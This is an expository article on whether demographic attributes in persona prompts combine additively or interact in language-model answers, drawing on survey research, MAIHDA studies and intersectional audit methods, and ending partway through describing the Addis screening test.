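# Additive and interactive effects of demographic attributes in persona-prompted language models

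## What it means for two identities to add or interact

A persona prompt asks a language model to answer as, or about, a person with stated attributes, such as a retiree in India or a devout rural voter. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers use these prompts to pilot surveys, repeat experiments on simulated participants and populate social simulations. Real people have many attributes at once, so a useful prompt usually names several. When a model is told to answer as a Black woman, its answers may shift by the amount "Black" causes alone plus the amount "woman" causes alone, in which case the two attributes add. If the combined shift differs from that sum, they interact.

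The question matters most for small groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, point out that one wave of a major US survey panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans. With a sample that small, a percentage near one half has a margin of error of about ±18 points, which makes the estimate close to useless. A language model can simulate a thousand Black Republicans at almost no cost. Simulation is most tempting where there are the fewest real people to check it against, and a researcher who uses it relies on how the model combines "Black" and "Republican".

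Whether two identities have additive effects on a model's answers, whether they have additive effects on people's answers, and whether the two patterns match are separate questions. A model could show additive effects where people show an interaction. It could also show the same large interaction that people do, which would make it a good simulator even though its effects are not additive.

### Four prompts

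This example uses invented figures. A model answers the same survey question, such as whether the minimum wage should rise, under four prompts.

| Attributes in the prompt | A (Black) | B (woman) | Share agreeing | Regression terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 50% | b0 |
| Black | 1 | 0 | 70% | b0 + b1 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 70% | b0 + b2 |
| Black and woman | 1 | 1 | 87% | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 |

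The *shift* of an attribute is the difference between the answers with it and the answers of some reference, here the prompt with no attribute. Both shifts are +20 points. The *additive prediction* for the combined persona is the reference plus the two shifts: 50 + 20 + 20 = 90%. The *interaction* is the departure from that prediction, and since the model gave 87%, it is −3 points. (A combined persona that agreed 90% of the time would be more extreme than either single one, and there would still be no interaction. Exceeding each part is a much weaker condition than exceeding their sum.)

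The interaction is also a difference of differences. Adding "woman" to the blank prompt raises agreement by 20 points, while adding it to a prompt that already contains "Black" raises agreement by 17. The interaction is the second effect minus the first, or −3 points. Comparing the effects of adding "Black" with and without "woman" gives the same number.

The last column of the table shows why researchers can read the same number off a regression. Write y = b0 + b1A + b2B + b3AB, where A and B are 1 if the prompt names the attribute and 0 if it does not. The product AB is 1 only for the combined persona, so b3 appears in the bottom row alone. Take the bottom row, subtract the two middle rows and add back the top one. Everything cancels except b3:

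b3 = y(A and B) − y(A) − y(B) + y(none) = 87 − 70 − 70 + 50 = −3.

Epidemiologists call this quantity the interaction contrast, the term used in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses the same expression for patients who receive both, one or neither of two treatments.

When a survey question has more than two answers, a shift is a list of differences, one for each option. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use the example of a question about how much people worry about paying bills. In the whole population, 34% worry a lot, 40% a little and 26% not at all; among people who earn $100,000 or more, the shares are 12%, 43% and 45%. The shift, up to rounding, is −22, +2 and +20 points. They summarize its size by the total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their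 answers for the two distributions to match, which here is 22%. Shifts are added separately for each option, and the result can fall below 0% or above 100%. For example, if two attributes each raise agreement from 50% to 80%, adding their shifts gives a prediction of 110%. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos add up survey distributions, they set any negative share to zero and rescale the rest.

The size of an interaction also depends on the reference from which shifts are measured. A persona study can use a prompt that leaves out race as its reference. Every survey respondent has a race, so studies of people measure shifts from the whole population or from the people who have neither attribute. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) uses the average over all its personas. In a table with two equally common values of each attribute, the departure from additivity measured this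 way is exactly a quarter of the difference of differences above. If one is zero, so is the other, so both measures agree on whether the effects are additive, but a 2-point interaction in one study may be an 8-point interaction in another.

### The verdict depends on the scale

Instead of the percentage points used so far, statisticians often work with log odds, the logarithm of the share who agree divided by the share who disagree. On that scale, 50% is 0 and 70% is about 0.85. Two shifts of that size from 50% add up to about 1.69, which converts back to about 84.5%.

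The additive prediction for the combined persona is 90% on the probability scale and 84.5% on the log-odds scale. The model's 87% is 3 points below the first figure and 2.5 points above the second. A linear regression will therefore show that "Black" and "woman" partly cancel, while a logistic regression fitted to the same four numbers will show that they reinforce each other, and both results are correct. *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, a review of developmental disorders, warns that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale.

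Ratios are a further possibility, and an awkward one.

| How the shifts combine | Prediction for the combined persona | What 87% amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points add | 90% | a negative interaction |
| Log odds add | 84.5% | a positive interaction |
| Ratios of "agree" shares multiply | 98% | a negative interaction |
| Ratios of "disagree" shares multiply | 82% | a positive interaction |

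On a ratio scale, the predicted effect of combining two attributes depends on which answer the analyst counts. If each attribute alone raises agreement from 50% to 70%, it multiplies agreement by 1.4, so the prediction for both together is 98% agreement. But each attribute also multiplies disagreement by 0.6, which predicts 18% disagreement and therefore 82% agreement. Percentage points and log odds at least avoid this problem.

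The same applies to real data. If two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. The table shows why, because a persona at exactly 90% matches the prediction from adding percentage points but none of the others. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a study of genes and environments, states more generally that any non-linear rescaling of an additive outcome will produce interactions, given enough data to detect them. Persona studies have plenty of data because simulating respondents costs little.

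Rounding is also a rescaling, and it can create an interaction. Suppose that a model's underlying attitude on a five-point scale is 3.0 with neither of two attributes named, 3.4 with either one and 3.8 with both. Each attribute adds 0.4, so the effects add exactly. Rounded to whole numbers, the answers become 3, 3 and 4, which is an interaction of a full point. Rahul and colleagues found that rounding created interactions in synthetic answers that had contained none.

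An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect will persist under any rescaling that keeps the answers in order. For example, "woman" might raise agreement when it stands alone but lower it for a persona who is already a Republican. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the parallel example of a gene that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another. For interactions without such a reversal, the choice of scale has to depend on the purpose. Percentage points are the natural choice for someone who wants to know how far off a simulated poll will be. Log odds suit questions about the model's workings, because a language model gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores to probabilities with an exponential formula, so two influences that add in the scores also add in log odds. Because b3 is a different quantity in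 a linear regression than in a logistic one, the two values cannot be compared directly.

### Isolated and averaged shifts

The shifts in the minimum-wage example are *isolated* shifts, because each comes from a prompt that names only one attribute. Many studies measure a different quantity, the *averaged* shift. They generate personas that each have a sex, a race, an age and so on, and then compare, for example, the average answer of all the women with the average answer of everyone.

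In a hypothetical model, each attribute has two values, which shift the answer by +10 and −10 points when the prompt names them alone. When a prompt names two attributes, the model gives each one half its usual weight. If A and B are the +10 values of two different attributes, together they shift the answer by 5 + 5 = +10 points. Adding the shifts measured in isolation predicts +20, so by that measure the interaction is −10 points, as large in magnitude as the effect of either attribute alone.

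Now cross the two values of each attribute in full:

| | B (+10 alone) | Other value of B (−10 alone) |
|---|---|---|
| **A (+10 alone)** | +10 | 0 |
| **Other value of A (−10 alone)** | 0 | −10 |

Moving from the lower row to the upper row adds 10 points in both columns, so the difference of differences is 10 − 0 − 0 + (−10) = 0. This table, which comes from the same model, is therefore additive.

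A design that uses isolated shifts tests whether an attribute keeps its full effect when a second attribute is added. A full crossing tests only whether the attribute has the same effect at every value of the second attribute. An attribute could therefore lose 95% of its effect when combined with another and still count as additive in a full crossing, provided that it lost 95% in every cell. In symbols, let the combined answer be the reference plus α times A's isolated shift plus β times B's. The crossing is additive for any fixed α and β, but the isolated shifts add in general only if α = β = 1.

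Halving is a plausible rule, since people often do much the same. Psychologists who use Information Integration Theory, Norman Anderson's account of how people combine pieces of information into one judgement, distinguish adding from averaging. In *Modeling Emotional Valence Integration From Voice and Touch*, Tsalamlal, Amorim and colleagues (2018) played emotional voices to participants and blew jets of air on their arms, separately and together, and asked how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was. Participants mostly averaged. With equal weights, adding and averaging both produce an additive table when every trial has two cues, but the single-cue trials distinguish them.

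In language models the loss of strength can be far greater than half. Zhou and colleagues measure a persona effect as the change in the log odds of one answer over another when a single attribute changes value. They measured it first with short prompts about one attribute, then with a trait statement placed inside a full written profile. In base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, the trait's effect in the profile was only 2 to 10% of its size in isolation. Effects that small are sensitive to numerical precision, the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the comparison cannot separate a real interaction between meanings from the effects of the profile's greater length and the trait's position within it. Still, the result means that an attribute's effect in isolation is a poor guide to its effect in a detailed persona.

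When attributes interact, the average effect of one depends on how common the others are among the personas. The standard measure of an average effect in survey research is the average marginal component effect, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014 for conjoint experiments, where respondents choose between profiles with randomly assigned attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute moves from a reference level to another, with the other attributes held fixed, averaged over the joint distribution of those other attributes. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) likewise treats a factor's main effect as an average of its effects at each combination of the other factors, weighted by how common each combination is. Suppose A raises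 agreement by 20 points among personas with B and does nothing among the rest. The average effect of A is then 10 points if half the personas have B, but 2 points if one in ten does, even though the model is the same. If A and B did not interact, the share of personas with B would not change the average effect of A.

### Collapse is an interaction

A combined persona *collapses* when it answers much as if the prompt had named only one of its attributes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos report this as the usual outcome in their comparison of personas with real groups in Pew surveys. It may look like a different kind of failure from a statistical interaction, since nothing new emerges from the combination and something goes missing. On isolated shifts it is an interaction all the same. If the answer for A with B equals the answer for A, those two terms cancel in the formula and leave

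y(none) − y(B) = −(B's shift).

In the minimum-wage example, if the Black woman persona agreed 70% of the time, the same as the Black persona, the interaction would be −20 points. The interaction is larger in magnitude when the attribute that adds nothing to the combination, here gender, has a stronger effect on its own.

Complete collapse also differs from most interactions in that no change of scale can remove it. The lost attribute changes the answer when used alone but has no effect when combined with the other attribute, whether the effect is measured in points, log odds or ratios. Partial collapse can disappear when the scale changes. If B adds 20 points alone and 5 points on top of A, a scale that stretches the upper end far enough will make the effects additive.

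A full crossing, however, can hide collapse altogether. If a model always answers from race and ignores sex whenever a prompt names both, its answers will differ by race but not by sex, and they will contain no interaction, because sex has the same effect (none) for every race. The only sign of collapse will be an average shift of zero for sex, which an analyst could easily take to mean that the model does not distinguish men from women at all. A crossing can reveal the problem if the attribute that survives changes from one combination to the next. Two findings that seem to contradict each other, that two attributes collapse into one and that most pairs of attributes do not interact, could therefore both be true of the same model. Rennard and Xypolopoulos start from personas with one attribute, whereas Rahul and colleagues, who audited models with ten thousand Indian personas, gave every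 persona six attributes and took averages.

### Crenshaw's claim

Much of the interest in crossed groups goes back to a legal argument in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989), which examined how American courts treated Black women who sued their employers. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women challenged a seniority system under which all the Black women the company had hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. The court saw no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim, recommended joining it to another lawsuit, and would not let the plaintiffs combine the two claims. Crenshaw argued that considering race and sex separately makes Black women invisible, since their experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

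Rahul and colleagues quote that phrase and read it literally, as saying that the effect exceeds the sum, so a test should look for departures from the sum. This is a reasonable translation, and they call it a working definition, not the theory's own. Crenshaw's account is broader than the phrase. She writes that Black women sometimes meet discrimination much like white women's, sometimes share the experiences of Black men, often suffer the combined effects of both kinds, and sometimes suffer discrimination specifically as Black women. An additive model describes the combined effects. If Black women suffer only as much harm as white women in a workplace that also harms Black men, their harm is less than the sum. The theory allows all of these cases, so no sign or size of b3 could confirm or refute it.

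Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) argue in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* that intersectionality concerns the experiences people have at a given social position and the systems that produce them, whereas a regression captures the effects of those experiences on a measured outcome. Real discrimination aimed only at Black women might still produce no significant interaction in a regression on blood sugar or poll answers. Evans and colleagues conclude that failing to find an interaction neither proves nor disproves intersectionality, which they regard more as a framework for asking questions than as a hypothesis to test. The systematic review *Intersectionality in quantitative research* records a related worry among scholars that the idea loses its concern with social power and structural inequality as it spreads to other disciplines.

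"Greater than the sum" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what to sum and on what scale. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another of Crenshaw's cases, white men held 70.3 to 76.8% of first-level supervisory posts and Black women held 0 to 2.2%, but the figures alone do not settle whether to compare such shares by subtraction or by division. Survey answers are also not harms, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos limit their claims accordingly. They test whether the opinion distributions of two groups combine to give the distribution of the people who belong to both, and they say that the result neither captures nor contradicts the account of intersectionality as lived experience and social structure.

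## What human surveys show about crossed groups

A model that does not combine the effects of two identities additively is a poor simulator only if those effects are additive in people's own answers. Much of the evidence on people comes from health and education research that uses multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). This method splits the differences between crossed groups into an additive part and a remainder.

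### How MAIHDA measures the additive share

A regression can test for interactions by including a product term for every combination of attributes, but the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable. *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* (Prior, Evans and colleagues, 2022) sorts London pupils by term of birth, gender, free school meals, special educational needs and ethnicity, giving 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 144 groups. A full regression would need 10 coefficients for the attributes and 133 for their combinations. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models* (Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues, 2024) notes that gathering enough data for such a model can be prohibitive.

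MAIHDA replaces the 133 coefficients with a single number, the variance of the groups' departures from the additive prediction. To find it, the analyst fits two models. The starting model contains no attributes at all, only a separate level for each group:

score = overall mean + group effect + individual residual.

The variance of the group effects measures how far apart the groups are. Dividing it by the total variance gives the share of the variation among pupils that lies between groups.

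The analyst then adds a coefficient for each attribute value, such as girl, summer-born or Black. The group effect now measures how far each group's average lies from the sum of its attributes' effects. If those effects add perfectly, the variance of the group effect falls to zero. The additive share is the proportion by which the between-group variance falls when these coefficients are added.

Prior and colleagues applied this to pupils' test and examination scores from 2018/19, expressed in standard deviations (SD).

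| | Age 11 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 90,744 | 71,321 |
| Variance within groups | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| Variance between groups, no attributes in the model | 0.320 | 0.261 |
| Variance between groups, additive effects in the model | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Additive share | 96.8% | 96.1% |

The crossed groups account for 30% of the variance in scores at age 11 and 25% at age 16, whereas schools typically account for 10 to 20%. Almost all of the difference between groups is additive.

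The 97% figure makes departures from the additive prediction look small because it compares variances, which are squared quantities. A between-group variance of 0.010 means that a group typically departs from the prediction by about 0.1 SD. Before the attributes enter the model, groups typically lie about 0.57 SD from the mean, so the departures are about a sixth as large as the original differences, even though the ratio of the variances is about a thirtieth. Special educational needs also dominate the total, with an effect of −1.07 SD at age 11, and this raises the additive share whatever the effects of the other attributes. Free school meals, a marker of low family income, have an effect of −0.28 SD, and a departure of 0.1 SD is more than a third of that.

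The departures from the additive model are also too regular to be chance. At age 11, 38% of groups differ significantly from the model's prediction, and for 24% of groups the difference is also larger than 0.1 SD, which education researchers often consider meaningful. At age 16, the figures are 36% and 22%. The two age cohorts contain different children, yet their departures correlate at about 0.70. Most of the pattern comes from the interaction between ethnicity and free school meals. Black pupils on free school meals score higher than the additive model predicts, while White and Mixed-ethnicity pupils on free school meals tend to score lower. When Prior and colleagues added this interaction to the model, the remaining between-group variance fell by 45% at age 11 and by 85% at age 16.

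Other applications show a similar balance between additive and interactive effects. In *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, additive effects explain 86% of the variance between groups. Interactions explain the other 14%, which is 1.9% of the variance between individuals. Few groups depart significantly from the additive predictions, though one departs relatively far. Prior and colleagues cite a German study of reading achievement by Keller and colleagues in which additive effects also predominated. Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe this as the general finding of the MAIHDA literature.

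That finding describes a set of groups as a whole, so individual groups can still be exceptions. Evans and colleagues imagine a study of 384 groups in which the effects of the attributes add perfectly for 383 groups and one group has a large interaction. The additive share would be close to 100%, and the exception would show up only in the estimates for individual groups.

Those estimates are least reliable for the smallest groups. MAIHDA pulls each one toward the additive prediction, a correction called shrinkage, to keep chance results in small samples from looking like interactions. The standard formula multiplies a group's observed departure by V / (V + W/n), where V is the variance between groups, W is the variance within them and n is the group's size. With the London figures for age 11, this retains 98% of the observed departure for a group of 4,000 pupils and about 16% for a group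 of 15. Even if a group of 15 really did depart from the additive prediction, its estimate would be nearly additive.

### Adding the shifts of real survey groups

The closest test of the assumption behind persona prompts measures opinions rather than examination scores or body mass. It is the human half of the study by Rennard and Xypolopoulos, which used 15 waves of the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's survey panel, from 2017 to 2021. Each wave had 67 to 128 multiple-choice questions and 2,524 to 10,221 respondents, and the subjects included crime, science, religion and the economy. They formed groups from seven attributes (age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education) and measured each group's shift from the whole population on each question.

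For every pair of attributes, they then compared two predictions of the crossed group's shift: the sum of the two single shifts, and whichever single shift was closer to the actual one, as if only one attribute counted. They scored both against the actual shift by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of differences point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitudes. They included only crossed groups with at least 100 respondents to the question, which left 236,752 combinations of group and question.

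The sum was the closest match to the recorded combined shift 44.4% of the time. A rate below half is weak evidence against addition, because the comparison gives the single shifts two chances to benefit from sampling noise and the sum only one. In an invented example, a question has three answers. Attribute A shifts them by −10, 0 and +10 points, and B shifts them by 0, −10 and +10. If the attributes add exactly, the true combined shift is −10, −10 and +20, which has a similarity of 1 with the sum and 0.87 with each single shift. But in a sample of 100 people, each percentage has a standard error of four or five points. If the survey records −16, −5 and +21, the similarity is 0.96 for the sum and 0.97 for A, so A is the closer match. An error in the other direction could have made B the closest.

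Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore measured how often the sum would win if addition were exactly true. They built artificial crossed groups whose true answers were the population's plus the two shifts, drew a random sample from each at the real group's size, and ran the same contest. The sum won 49.3% of the time, which is the noise ceiling, the best score a perfectly additive population could achieve. The sum's win rate for real people was nine-tenths of that ceiling. For GPT-4o-mini, scored on the same groups, it was less than a third of the model's own ceiling. Among real groups with at least 200 respondents, the sum won 47.8% of the time, against a ceiling of 52.5%.

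Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute the remaining gap to noise, because the score and the ceiling rise together as groups get larger. This is doubtful because the ceiling already allows for sampling noise in the crossed group, and the gap barely closes, from 4.9 points to 4.7. A small, real departure from addition would produce the same pattern, and so would sampling noise in the single shifts, which was absent from the artificial groups.

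Two further measurements quantify any departure from addition. In the first, Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated the weights α and β on the two single shifts that best fit the crossed group. Perfect addition would give weights of 1 and 1, and complete collapse 1 and 0. Both median weights were 0.95, and the median total was 1.83 (medians need not add up). The second measurement compared squared distances from the population's answers. On average, crossed groups were very slightly closer to the population than addition predicted, by 0.0008, compared with an average squared distance of 0.0147 for pairs.

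Part of this shortfall may come from how survey groups overlap. Suppose, again with invented figures, that being Black raises agreement with a statement by 10 points and being a Democrat raises it by 20, with no interaction. Black people are 10% of the population, Democrats are 45%, and 80% of Black people are Democrats. Black respondents as a whole are then 16 points above the population average, because their shift includes some of the effect of party, and Democrats are about 12 points above it. These shifts sum to 28 points, but Black Democrats are only 20 points above average. Adding whole-group shifts counts the overlap twice, so the sum can differ from the crossed group's actual shift even when a regression would find a product term of zero.

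MAIHDA avoids this problem because each of its coefficients holds the other attributes fixed. In the London data, for example, pupils on free school meals score 0.48 SD below other pupils at age 11, but the gap is 0.28 SD in the model that includes the other attributes. How well the simple sum works for the Pew groups suggests that this kind of overlap is modest for most pairs and questions, or that real interactions happen to offset it.

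In practice, adding the shifts for single attributes predicts a crossed group's answers well. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated these shifts from a random half of the respondents, added them, and compared the result with the crossed group's answers in the other half. On average, 10.6% of respondents would have had to change their answers for the two to match. Two random halves of the same crossed group differed by 13.4%. For a small group, the summed shifts of its two larger parent groups therefore predict its answers better than a second sample of the group does. This supports addition as a forecasting tool more than it shows that interactions are absent, since sampling noise of that size would hide an interaction of several points.

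Single attributes shift the answers to these questions by about 4 to 9% of respondents on average, with gender at the low end and religion at the high end. For shifts this small, adding percentage points and adding log odds give nearly the same prediction, except for answers that few people choose. Adding percentage points gave at least one answer a negative share in 15.1% of the pairs.

### Why additive groups still grow more distinctive

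In the same data, groups defined by more attributes differ more from the population on average. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured distinctiveness as the squared distance between a group's answers and the population's, minus the amount expected from sampling noise. The average was 0.0082 for groups with one attribute, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three, a 2.5-fold increase from one attribute to three.

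Addition alone can produce this pattern, so it is not by itself a sign that something new emerges when identities combine. If two attributes each shift agreement by +10 points for half the population and by −10 for the other half, crossing them gives four groups, with shifts of +20, 0, 0 and −20. The average absolute shift is still 10, but the average squared shift doubles from 100 to 200. With three such attributes it is 300. As long as the shifts are unrelated to one another, the average squared shift grows in proportion to the number of attributes, because the shifts add up in some groups and cancel out in others.

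By that rule, groups defined by three attributes should be three times as distinctive as groups defined by one, and real groups fall a little short. But the overall averages mix different attributes at each stage. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the calculation separately for each of the 35 possible sets of three attributes, the median growth was 2.9-fold (range 2.1 to 4.6), about what addition predicts. A crossed group can also be less distinctive than its parents, as the two groups at zero in the example are. A survey researcher who expects every added attribute to make a persona more unusual will therefore be wrong about many personas.

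### Interactions in opinion and voting

Some interactions are nevertheless sizable and well known to political scientists. The best documented is between education and politics. On some scientific questions, the gap between liberals and conservatives is wider among people with more education, a pattern researchers call a funnel.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, tested for interactions in the General Social Survey, a nationally representative survey of Americans. For each of six scientific issues, they fitted a regression of people's agreement with the scientific evidence on their education, scientific knowledge, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and other characteristics. They then added product terms one at a time, crossing political or religious identity with general education, having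 a science education, or science literacy test scores. The table gives the terms for political conservatism. A negative number means that each step toward conservatism lowers agreement more among the better educated, and bold marks significance at the 1% level.

| Issue | Respondents | General education | Science education | Science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | **−0.044** | **−0.123** | **−0.031** |
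| Climate change | 141 | −0.051 | **−0.353** | **−0.095** |
| Big Bang | 2,058 | **−0.092** | **−0.270** | −0.022 |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | **−0.081** | **−0.269** | **−0.037** |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Genetically modified foods | 835 | 0.027 | −0.053 | 0.002 |

The top two rows come from linear regressions and the others from logistic ones, so the sizes of the coefficients are not comparable between the two sets. The logistic coefficient of −0.269 means that, among people with a science education, each step toward conservatism multiplies the odds of accepting human evolution by a further 0.76. Including the terms for religious fundamentalism, 16 of the 36 product terms were significant at the 1% level, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce more than one or two. None of the 16 concerned nanotechnology or genetically modified foods, which have been controversial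 but have not become part of the wider conflict between left and right.

This survey only partly supports the most commonly cited example, climate change. Conservatism interacts significantly with science education and science literacy, but not with general education. The interaction with science literacy accounts for 9.6% of the variance that the other predictors leave unexplained, by far the largest such figure in the study, but it is based on only 141 people. In a sample that small, only a large estimate can reach significance, so the true effect is probably smaller. Drummond and Fischhoff cite earlier studies that did find that the partisan gap on climate change widens with general education.

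A large interaction can coexist with almost no average effect. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, a study of attitudes to immigration, describes a large American survey by Kahan and colleagues in which scientific literacy had only a weak negative correlation with concern about climate change, but more knowledgeable respondents were more divided along cultural and political lines. Drummond and Fischhoff likewise summarize the literature as showing that concern rises with literacy scores among liberals and falls among conservatives. The effect of literacy changes direction between the two groups, so rescaling the measure of concern cannot make it additive.

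Demographic attributes also interact in how people vote. *Deep Interactions with MRP* (Ghitza and Gelman, 2013) examined turnout and vote choice in the 2004 and 2008 presidential elections using multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), a method for estimating how small groups vote. A regression predicts the vote of each type of person in each state, borrowing information from similar types where data are thin, and the analyst then weights the predictions by how many such people live there. Earlier models had mostly added the effects of demographic and geographic characteristics, while the models in this paper let those effects depend on one another. The paper's entry in FORRT's replication database lists one preregistered replication, by Lei and colleagues in 2017, with a mixed outcome. The general pattern of income and voting held, but some states differed.

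Examples of interactions are easy to find in election data. In an atlas of the 2008 election, Gelman plotted support for Obama by age and education and found a strong correlation with education among young voters but not among older ones. In *Wanna know what happened in 2016?*, Gelman (2018) presents an analysis of YouGov pre-election polls with Trangucci, Ali and Rivers. In their analysis, the gap between men's and women's votes grew with age, and in most states it was wider at the lowest and highest levels of education than in between.

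Specialists in MRP disagree about whether to include interactions in their models. *Mister P what's its secret sauce* (2013) advises that interactions between individual characteristics are unnecessary, and that four-way interactions do not help with small samples. Goplerud (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, argues that comparisons with machine learning have often been unfair because the MRP models omitted potentially important interactions. MRP models that included them nearly matched or outperformed machine learning. These positions are easier to reconcile given that the advice against interactions comes from work on improving MRP's estimates of opinion in whole states. There, a group above the additive prediction can offset another below it, which cannot happen in an estimate for a single small crossed group.

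### Whether the two kinds of evidence conflict

In the same survey, effects can add almost perfectly on average and still show a strong funnel on particular questions. Suppose that conservatives as a whole are 10 points less likely than the population to agree with a statement about climate change, and that education has next to no effect on its own. Among conservatives with degrees the shift is −15 points, and among an equal number without degrees it is −5. The effect of conservatism is three times as large among those with degrees, but the contest in the Pew data would barely reflect this. The summed prediction for both groups is about −10, the same as conservatism's own shift. Both predictions point in the right direction for both groups, and cosine similarity ignores length, so the contest is close to a tie even though the real shifts are −15 and −5. The best-fitting weights on conservatism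 are 1.5 with a degree and 0.5 without, so the median weight of 1 doesn't show the difference either.

The comparison of squared distances is more sensitive to this pattern, since the average of 225 and 25 is 125, while addition predicts 100. But Rennard and Xypolopoulos averaged that comparison over 21 pairs of attributes and well over a thousand questions. A funnel that involves one pair and appears only on questions that divide the parties would barely change the average.

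Shares of variance can also make an interaction look small. On stem cell research, Drummond and Fischhoff's additive regression explains 15% of the variance in opinion, and the product of conservatism and science literacy adds roughly another 1.6%. By the standard of a MAIHDA study, this question would count as about 90% additive, even though its funnel is highly significant. The same calculation for climate change puts the interaction at nearly a third of what the model explains, subject to the doubts about 141 respondents. Near-additivity therefore describes the typical survey question well, but not the exceptions. To reproduce people's opinions, a language model would have to combine attributes mostly additively, but also widen the partisan gap for educated personas on evolution and not on genetically modified foods.

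The tests also provide the least evidence about the groups that are most attractive to simulate. The Pew test required 100 respondents per group and question, which excluded groups such as Black Republicans, who number about thirty in a typical wave. It covered only pairs of attributes, so the evidence that the effects of three attributes are additive comes from the growth in distinctiveness and from MAIHDA studies of other outcomes. Its results apply only to Americans' answers to closed questions in English.

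Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest a different reconciliation, that group averages can be additive while individual outcomes are not, and cite Ghitza and Gelman for the importance of interactions in predicting individuals. This is possible. If belonging to two groups raises the chance of a "yes" to 10 points above the additive prediction for half of the people in both groups and lowers it to 10 points below for the rest, their average still matches the additive prediction, although no individual's chance does. But this distinction does not settle the disagreement, because Ghitza and Gelman's estimates of turnout and vote choice are themselves group averages. A likelier explanation is that voting differs from the average Pew question.

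The gap between groups and individuals matters more for what a persona can represent. Even in London, where five attributes separate pupils unusually well, about 70% of the variance in scores at age 11 is between pupils who share all five. The Pew comparison takes one question at a time, so it would not detect a simulator that matched a crossed group's answers to every question but combined them into people who do not exist. For instance, the simulator could give the group's strictest views on crime and its most lenient views on immigration to the same respondents when in reality different members hold them.

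## Statistical tests for interactions and how often they err

Many audits of language models use a test for interactions that purely additive effects can pass. The test flags a group defined by two attributes when the model's answers for that group lie farther from a reference, such as the average persona or the most privileged one, than its answers for either attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues found versions of this test in audits of hiring, medical question answering and science education. When they applied it to synthetic answers that contained no interactions, it produced dozens of false findings per dataset.

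### Why exceeding each part is not enough

In their example, a model rates personas for anxiety and depression. It rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression than a Hindu man. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman scores 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression than the Hindu man. The two shifts are at right angles because they are on different scales, so her distance from him is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Because 5 is greater than both 3 and 4, the rule flags Muslim women even though the effects don't interact.

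Rahul and colleagues prove exactly when this happens. Let u and v be the two shifts, each a list of differences, with u at least as long as v. Without an interaction, the combined shift is u + v, and its squared length is |u|² + |v|² + 2u·v. The rule flags the group when this exceeds |u|², which is the case whenever

u·v > −|v|²/2.

The dot product u·v is the product of the two shifts' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The condition holds at every angle below 120° when the shifts are equally long, and below about 112° when their lengths are 3 and 4. Only pairs of attributes that push the answers in largely opposite directions fail the condition.

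Rahul and colleagues measured how often the combined shift was longer than both single shifts in synthetic data without interactions. It was longer for 75.5% of crossed groups when they summarized the answers as nine personality and symptom scores, and for 89.5% when they used every questionnaire item separately. In the real answers of 13 models, the share on the nine scores was 75 to 83%, so a combined shift longer than both single shifts is hardly evidence of an interaction.

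The rule also misses real interactions. Suppose Muslim women depart from the additive prediction by 1.5 points. If the departure is in the same direction as the combined shift, their distance from the reference grows from 5 to 6.5. If it is at right angles to that shift, the distance is √(5² + 1.5²) = 5.22, barely more than 5. If "Muslim" lowered anxiety by 4 points instead of raising depression, the additive prediction would be 3 − 4 = −1. A departure of 1.5 points in any direction would then leave the group at most 2.5 points from the reference, closer than either attribute alone, so the rule could not flag it.

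Departures at right angles are not rare, because two randomly chosen directions are usually close to perpendicular when a profile contains many answers. According to Rahul and colleagues, these departures also matter most to theories of intersectionality, because the combination changes something that neither attribute changes by itself. The rule can still find the groups that a model treats worst, which may be what an auditor of harm needs, but those groups may rank worst only because the separate effects of their attributes add up.

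### How Addis works

Rahul and colleagues designed a replacement, Addis (Additive Intersectional Screen), and applied it to models' ratings of their 10,000 synthetic Indian personas. Each persona has a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste, and a model rates each persona on 82 questionnaire items. Addis then tests the 738 pairs of attribute values that at least 50 personas share.

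It begins with a regression that contains all six attributes and no product terms:

predicted answer = constant + gender + age + orientation + status + religion + caste.

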